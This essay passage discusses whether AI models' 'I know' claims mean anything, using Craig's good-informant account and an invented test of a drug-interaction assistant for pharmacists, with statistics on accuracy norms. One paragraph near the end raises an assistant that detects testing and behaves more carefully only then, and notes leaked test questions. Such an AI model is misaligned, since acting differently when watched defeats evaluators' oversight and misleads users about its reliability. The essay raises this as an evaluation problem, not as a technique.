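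Alternatively, the model might have the attitude that its words express. It is hard to say what relying on an answer would mean for a chatbot that only answers questions, but agents give researchers more behavior to observe. Suppose a coding agent writes "I know that this function returns a list" and then uses the function without checking, but looks it up when it writes "I'm not sure". Its words would then fit a policy of relying on some answers and not others. If it looked the function up equally often in both cases, there would be little reason to think "I know" expressed such a policy.

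A stricter test would be to alter the activations that lead the agent to skip the check and see whether it also stops saying "I know". Neither the steering experiment by Kumaran and colleagues nor Ackerman's game tested whether the words "I know" accompany the choice to answer. Even if they do, a realist could say the agent was reporting a belief and acting on it.

*Assertion and Belief* gives a reason to be cautious about inferring attitudes from correct usage. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on sentences like "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is". Both halves could be true, but nobody can sensibly assert them together, because asserting something presents you as believing it. The models mostly recognised that such sentences were odd, and accepted them much more often when the speaker was only reading the first half from a worksheet. But their judgments about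 what a speaker must believe didn't match what they would have a speaker say, and some models named Moore, the philosopher who discovered the paradox, in over 89% of their written reasoning. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models had learned a fact about sentences, not a requirement on speakers. A model might likewise have learned when people say "I know" without having the attitude they express by it. This isn't conclusive, since a philosopher can recite the rule about Moore's sentences and also have beliefs.

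If models lack the attitude, an expressivist can still hold that their words have the usual meaning. When a station loudspeaker announces "We apologise for the delay", the railway company is the one apologising. On this view, the developer similarly vouches for the model's answer. This is hard to accept when the developer has never seen the answer and instructs users, in its terms of use, to check everything. The view would be more plausible if the developer had trained the model to say "I know" only on kinds of question where it is right 99% of the time, and had told users so.

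The words might also invite the user to rely on the answer. The experiments by Steyvers and colleagues show that "I am sure" does this even when the model was instructed to say it, so the invitation needs no matching state in the model. But "I know" must mean more than this, because if Burundi is south of Rwanda, "I know that Tanzania is south of Rwanda" is false as well as a bad invitation. A speaker can also withdraw the invitation without taking back the claim, as in "I know it's Burundi, but don't take my word for it". This suggests that people, and perhaps models, use the sentence to invite reliance in addition to expressing its meaning.

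A quasi-realist user can reply "That's true" without settling any of this, because the reply expresses the user's own willingness to rely on the answer. The user would need to know more about the model to decide whether it had expressed a similar willingness.

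## A developer checks a model's knowledge claims without assuming realism

A user who reads "I know" in a chatbot's reply usually can't tell how often the chatbot is right when it writes this. The developer can find out and then decide whether users should see those words. Edward Craig's *Knowledge and the State of Nature* (1990) is a useful starting point because Craig asks what people need the concept of knowledge for before asking what knowledge is.

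### Craig's good informant

Craig imagines a small community whose members cooperate but have different skills, so they depend on one another for information. Someone on the ground who wants to find out whether a tiger is coming should ask a person at the top of a tree. Craig thinks people in this situation would need a way to mark out good informants. Kusch and McKenna (2018), in *The genealogical method in epistemology*, list six things that typically make someone a good informant for a particular inquirer:

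- They are likely enough to be right for what the inquirer needs.
- They are honest.
- They can get the inquirer to believe the answer.
- The inquirer can reach them.
- The inquirer can understand them.
- They have some property that the inquirer can detect and that goes with being right, such as being up a tree.

These conditions aren't strict, and the concept is still useful when some are missing. The concept changes when people start recommending informants to others, because they don't know how those others will use the answers. MacBain (2004), in *Epistemic Analysis and the Possibility of Good Informants*, quotes Craig's explanation of why the standard then rises: "we need not fear reproach if they follow our recommendation." The result is something like our concept of knowledge, which doesn't depend on any one inquirer's needs.

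A developer who labels an answer "known" is recommending the model to strangers as an informant. The label also has to be the sign by which users recognize a good informant, since they have little else to go on. In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus surveys the strategies people use to judge more familiar sources and argues that chatbots present a new difficulty.

Critics object that many knowledge attributions don't recommend anyone as an informant. In Mikkel Gerken's example, two friends who are already sure that the earth orbits the sun remark that Galileo knew it in 1616. Kusch and McKenna reply that the friends are saying he was a good informant at the time. They also allow that "knows" may have several basic functions, including the one Kappel emphasises, signalling that inquiry can stop. Richard Feldman describes someone who knows something but will never tell anyone. MacBain answers that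 such a person still ought to share it, but it seems simpler to say that they would be a good informant if they talked. A developer can't give a model the same credit for an answer it holds but doesn't give, because users need the answer.

Craig distinguishes informants, who understand why someone is asking, from mere sources of information. For example, a pharmacist who hears a question about two drugs may ask about the patient's kidneys before answering. A model that answers only the literal question is more like a thermometer, and Craig might deny that it knows anything. But people also need sources of information to be reliable and recognisable, so the developer can use most of the list whether the model is an informant or only a source of information.

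Craig's account is also compatible with several views about epistemic facts. A realist can say that there is a fact about who is a good enough informant, and an expressivist can say that calling someone a good enough informant expresses a willingness to rely on them. O'Sullivan (2023), in *Epistemic Fictionalism*, also asks what talk of knowledge is for, and concludes that nearly all of it is literally false. On her view, "know" literally implies that a mistake is impossible, and we use it as a metaphor for being well informed. So a developer can test whether a "known" mark is useful without settling whether the model knows anything, but showing that the mark is useful wouldn't prove that it does.

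### Testing an invented assistant

In this invented example, a developer has built an assistant that answers pharmacists' questions about drug interactions. It marks each answer "known" or "check this", and the developer has to decide whether to keep the "known" mark.

The developer begins by choosing the questions and the source of correct answers. They draw 1,000 questions at random from pharmacists' past questions, so that the results will apply to ordinary use. The choice of answer key matters because drug-interaction databases disagree. In *Screening for Potential Drug–Drug Interactions in Patients Receiving Anticoagulant Therapy*, Shareef, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) ran 130 prescriptions through three databases. Of the 1,143 interacting drug pairs that the databases listed between them, 70% appeared in only one database and 9% in all three. One database rated the interaction between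 apixaban, which prevents blood clots, and the painkiller diclofenac as major, another as moderate and the third as minor.

Research datasets can contain mistakes as well. Blotske, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Drug-drug interaction identification using large language models*, report that one widely used dataset lists warfarin and Coumadin as unrelated, although Coumadin is a brand name for warfarin. They took the answers for their own 750 cases from a standard reference, then had three pharmacists review each case independently and settle disagreements by consensus. The developer does the same, but asks whether a combination raises a particular risk, such as bleeding, and leaves out severity labels like "major". The developer also reports how many questions were dropped because the pharmacists couldn't agree, since those were probably hard.

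Next, before seeing any results, the developer writes down who will rely on the answers and how good the answers must be. The users will be pharmacists who act on "known" answers without looking them up. The developer's norm is that at least 90% of these answers must be right, and a regulator's norm is 95%. Both require the whole of a 95% confidence interval to lie above the threshold. (This 95% is a separate choice from the regulator's norm. It means that the method used to calculate the interval captures the true rate in about 95% of samples.)

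The developer then runs the test, and pharmacists grade the answers. The assistant marks 400 of its 1,000 answers as known, and 388 of those are right, or 97%. For a share *p* of *n* answers, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) gives a formula for the Wilson interval, which is equivalent to

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.97 and n = 400, this is 0.966 ± 0.017, or 94.8% to 98.3%. The simpler textbook formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), works badly for small samples. If a model got 20 out of 20 right, it would give an interval from 100% to 100%, while the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%. Many researchers don't calculate any interval. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, cites a finding that only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers report any statistics.

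If another language model had graded the answers, the developer would have had to correct for its mistakes. Arawjo describes a case in which an automated grader in "substantial agreement" with people would still have led a researcher to publish a false finding. The developer can estimate the grader's bias from a smaller set of human grades. Suppose the automated grader passes 97% of the 400 answers. Pharmacists regrade a random 100 and pass 94 of them, while the grader had passed 97 of the same 100. The simplest correction lowers the estimate for all 400 by three points, to 94%.

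The developer also measures calibration, stability and performance on unfamiliar questions. The assistant's average stated confidence in its "known" answers is 99%, two percentage points above its accuracy, so mistakes are three times as common as that confidence implies. To test stability, the developer asks each question in four more wordings, for example by using brand names or reversing the order of the drugs. The unfamiliar questions are about rare interactions or guidance issued after the assistant's training. According to a 2026 review, *Deep learning and generative AI for medical imaging and clinical decision support*, models have failed on these questions despite doing well on common interactions.

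| Answers | Number | Right | Share right | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked "known" | 400 | 388 | 97.0% | 94.8% to 98.3% |
| "Known", familiar question | 250 | 245 | 98.0% | 95.4% to 99.1% |
| "Known", unfamiliar question | 150 | 143 | 95.3% | 90.7% to 97.7% |
| "Known", same answer in every wording | 380 | 374 | 98.4% | 96.6% to 99.3% |
| "Known", answer changed with the wording | 20 | 14 | 70.0% | 48.1% to 85.5% |
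| Marked "check this" | 600 | 432 | 72.0% | 68.3% to 75.4% |

In the fourth step, the developer decides whether to endorse relying on the "known" answers. As a whole, they meet the developer's norm of 90% but narrowly miss the regulator's, because the interval starts at 94.8%. The developer keeps the mark.

Each week after release, pharmacists regrade 50 randomly chosen "known" answers that users have received. If an update to the assistant lowered the score to 366 right out of 400, the interval would run from 88.4% to 93.9%, and the developer would have to withdraw the mark under their own norm. The developer can also try to improve the mark. Marking an answer as known only if it stays the same when the question is reworded would have given 374 right out of 380, which meets both norms. But the developer thought of this rule after seeing the results, so they need to test it on new questions.

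### What the developer and the regulator disagree about

The developer and the regulator accept the same answer key, counts and intervals. They agree that the mark is informative, since 97% of the "known" answers are right and only 72% of the others. They also agree about familiar questions, where the "known" answers meet both norms. They disagree about the 150 answers to unfamiliar questions, which meet the 90% norm but not the 95% norm.

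More testing probably wouldn't end this disagreement. If the assistant's true rate on unfamiliar questions is 95.3%, the developer would need more than 15,000 "known" answers to such questions to show that the rate is above 95%. If the true rate is 93%, a large enough test would establish that, but the developer would still accept the answers and the regulator would still reject them.

They might also weigh errors differently. Suppose the assistant missed a real interaction in nine of its 12 wrong "known" answers and warned of one that doesn't exist in the other three. The regulator may care much more about the nine. But false warnings do harm too, because doctors who see too many start to ignore them. In *Evaluating a large language model (ChatGPT-5) for detecting potential drug–drug interactions*, Ceylan, Ekin and colleagues (2026) asked a 2025 version of ChatGPT-5 for only the serious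 interactions among intensive care patients' drugs. The reference database listed no interaction at all for 349 of the model's 726 warnings. Ceylan and colleagues don't treat the database as a gold standard, so some of these warnings may have been right. They also gave the model only lists of drugs, without doses or details of the patients' kidney function.

Like Ana and Bill, the developer and the regulator may be disagreeing about a fact or about which policy to adopt. Either way, they could agree to show the mark only on familiar questions and leave the rest of the dispute for later.

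A regulator can set out a procedure for checking an AI model without using the word "know" or relying on a theory of knowledge. *FDA Proposes Framework to Assess AI Model Output Credibility* (2025) describes a framework proposed by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for companies that use AI to support decisions about drugs. A company would define the question and the model's context of use, assess the risk, plan and carry out tests, document the results, and judge whether the model is adequate for that context. The framework is about credibility, meaning trust in the model's performance for a particular use. The existence of such a procedure doesn't show that expressivism is true.

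### Objections to the procedure

One objection is that using an answer key assumes somebody knows something. The developer trusts the assistant because it agrees with the pharmacists, and trusts the pharmacists partly because they agree with databases, whose editors relied on studies. If each comparison is useful only if the people behind the key know the answers, the developer needs another key to show that they do, and so on without end.

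The best reply is that the calculation requires the answer key to be true, but doesn't require a further fact that the pharmacists who wrote it know the answers. Whether apixaban and diclofenac together cause more bleeding is a fact about human bodies, and expressivists accept such facts. A developer who adds that the pharmacists know the answers is endorsing reliance on them. The developer should have reasons for this endorsement, and can trace them back through the databases to clinical trials until more checking isn't worth the effort. Realists also have to stop checking somewhere, because believing that there are epistemic facts doesn't show which answers are known.

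Mistakes in the key can still make the assistant's score too low or too high. Suppose the key is wrong about eight of the 400 questions. If the assistant was right about all eight, then eight of its 12 apparent mistakes were correct answers, and its true score is 396, or 99%. If it repeated the key's error every time, perhaps because it had learned from the same databases, its true score is 380, or 95%. Rechecking the 12 mismatches would not reveal these shared errors, so the pharmacists should also recheck some of the 388 answers that matched.

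The reply is also weaker where the key contains evaluations. Shareef and colleagues found that the databases Micromedex and Lexicomp gave similar overall ratings for the quality of the evidence, but Micromedex rated the interactions as more severe. The difference may partly reflect disagreement about how much risk should worry a doctor. An expressivist could treat "major interaction" the same way as "knowledge", so the developer kept severity labels out of the key.

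Another objection is that the norm is arbitrary. The exact number is somewhat arbitrary. If the assistant had got one more "known" answer right, the interval would have started at 95.1% and the answers as a whole would have met the regulator's norm. But the developer can defend a norm by pointing to how much harm mistakes do and how much work checks take, and can be wrong about either. Craig's account gives a reason to set the norm high when the developer doesn't know who will use the answers. Feldman objects that such a high standard would stop us from recommending anyone, even on trivial matters like where to get good coffee. A developer can avoid this by saying who the mark is for. A norm of 90% might suit pharmacists who want a quick first opinion, but it looks too low for the pharmacists in the example, who don't look the answers up.

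A developer could also train the assistant on the test questions, or on very similar ones, so that it scored well without being reliable elsewhere. The usual defence is to keep the questions secret and write new ones after training. If the assistant got 97% of the old questions right but only 88% of 200 new ones of the same kind, the developer should suspect that the old ones had leaked into its training data. If it did equally well on every new set, training for the test would have taught it the subject, which is not a problem.

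It is harder to guard against an assistant that can tell when it is being tested and answers more carefully during tests. The weekly checks help because they use answers from the assistant's ordinary work, but they can easily miss rare failures. If one "known" answer in 1,000 is dangerously wrong, a sample of 400 has a 67% chance of including none.

The last objection is that only a realist can say that a norm is wrong. Suppose a rival company marks answers as known when they are 60% likely to be right, and all its staff and customers approve. A quasi-realist can call this norm mistaken whatever anyone thinks of it, but a realist may suspect that this only expresses dislike. The best reply is that both would tell the company the same things, namely that 40 of every 100 "known" answers are wrong, that some patients will be harmed, and that the customers would probably stop relying on the mark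 if they understood this. If the company accepted all of it and didn't care, the regulator could still ban the mark. The realist could add that the company was missing a fact about knowledge, but no further test would demonstrate this.

Craig's account may give some reason to doubt realism. It traces our standards for knowledge to human needs, so creatures with different needs might have had different standards. Kusch and McKenna point out that explaining why people have a standard doesn't imply that all standards are equally good. They are still inclined to think the explanation undermines the idea that our standards track a single correct set, though they say this needs more investigation. If they are right, this is a problem for absolutists like Boghossian, but not for minimal realists, who don't need there to be a single correct set.

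### Checking a claim and checking a claimant

The invented test gives users a reason to trust an answer based on the assistant's record, but sometimes people can check the answer itself. In a proof assistant such as Lean, a person or a model writes a proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the rules. Whether the proof is valid doesn't depend on the model's record, calibration or honesty, so if the kernel rejects 999 of a model's 1,000 attempts, the one it accepts is as good as a proof from a model that never fails.

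People still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means. In Lean, subtracting a natural number from a smaller one gives 0, so a model can prove that 2 − 3 = 0. The proof is valid, but it will mislead anyone who thinks it is about ordinary subtraction. People also have to trust the kernel, although it is much smaller than a language model and easier to examine.

A checked proof doesn't show whether the model knows the theorem, because the model might have found the proof by trying steps at random. The mathematician who ran the check can still know the theorem. An expressivist can say that the mathematician relies on the claim without recommending the model as an informant. A process reliabilist can say that the model and the proof-checking kernel together form a reliable process, even if the model alone doesn't.

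Nothing like the kernel exists for drug interactions, but the assistant could show the studies behind each answer. US law treats some medical software more leniently when users can check its claims this way. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) lists the criteria for such software, one of which is that health professionals can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. A bare "known" mark would give them nothing to review. If they read the studies, they would still be trusting the researchers who carried them out, so the check would be less conclusive than the kernel's. Busy pharmacists may also not read the studies, in which case the assistant's record matters again.

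### When nobody can check the answers

Suppose a pharmacist asks about taking an old drug with one approved last month. Nobody has studied the combination, but the assistant marks its answer as known. The developer's closest evidence is that the assistant got 143 of 150 answers to unfamiliar questions right. But the pharmacists could grade those answers only because somebody had studied the interactions. Unstudied combinations may be harder, and the developer has no score for them.

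The developer can still collect some evidence. They could record the assistant's predictions about 200 unstudied combinations and grade them as studies appear over the next few years. They could also look for contradictions. If one answer is that a drug doubles the level of another and a later answer is that it has no effect, at least one of them is wrong. Finding no contradictions is weaker evidence. In the invented test, six of the 380 answers that stayed the same through every rewording were wrong, and nobody could have identified them without an answer key.

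The developer could also ask the assistant for its reasons and check them. The assistant might say that the new drug blocks a certain liver enzyme and that the body uses this enzyme to break down the old drug. Researchers may have established both facts separately, even if nobody has given the two drugs together. If so, the answer would be more credible, though the body might also break down the old drug in another way that the assistant left out.

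None of this gives the developer a success rate to compare with 90% or 95%, so they should label such answers as predictions rather than knowledge. A realist can say the assistant may know the answer even though nobody can establish that it does. A quasi-realist can say the same, meaning roughly that better information might lead them to endorse relying on the answer. In the meantime, both would advise the pharmacist to have someone monitor the patient.
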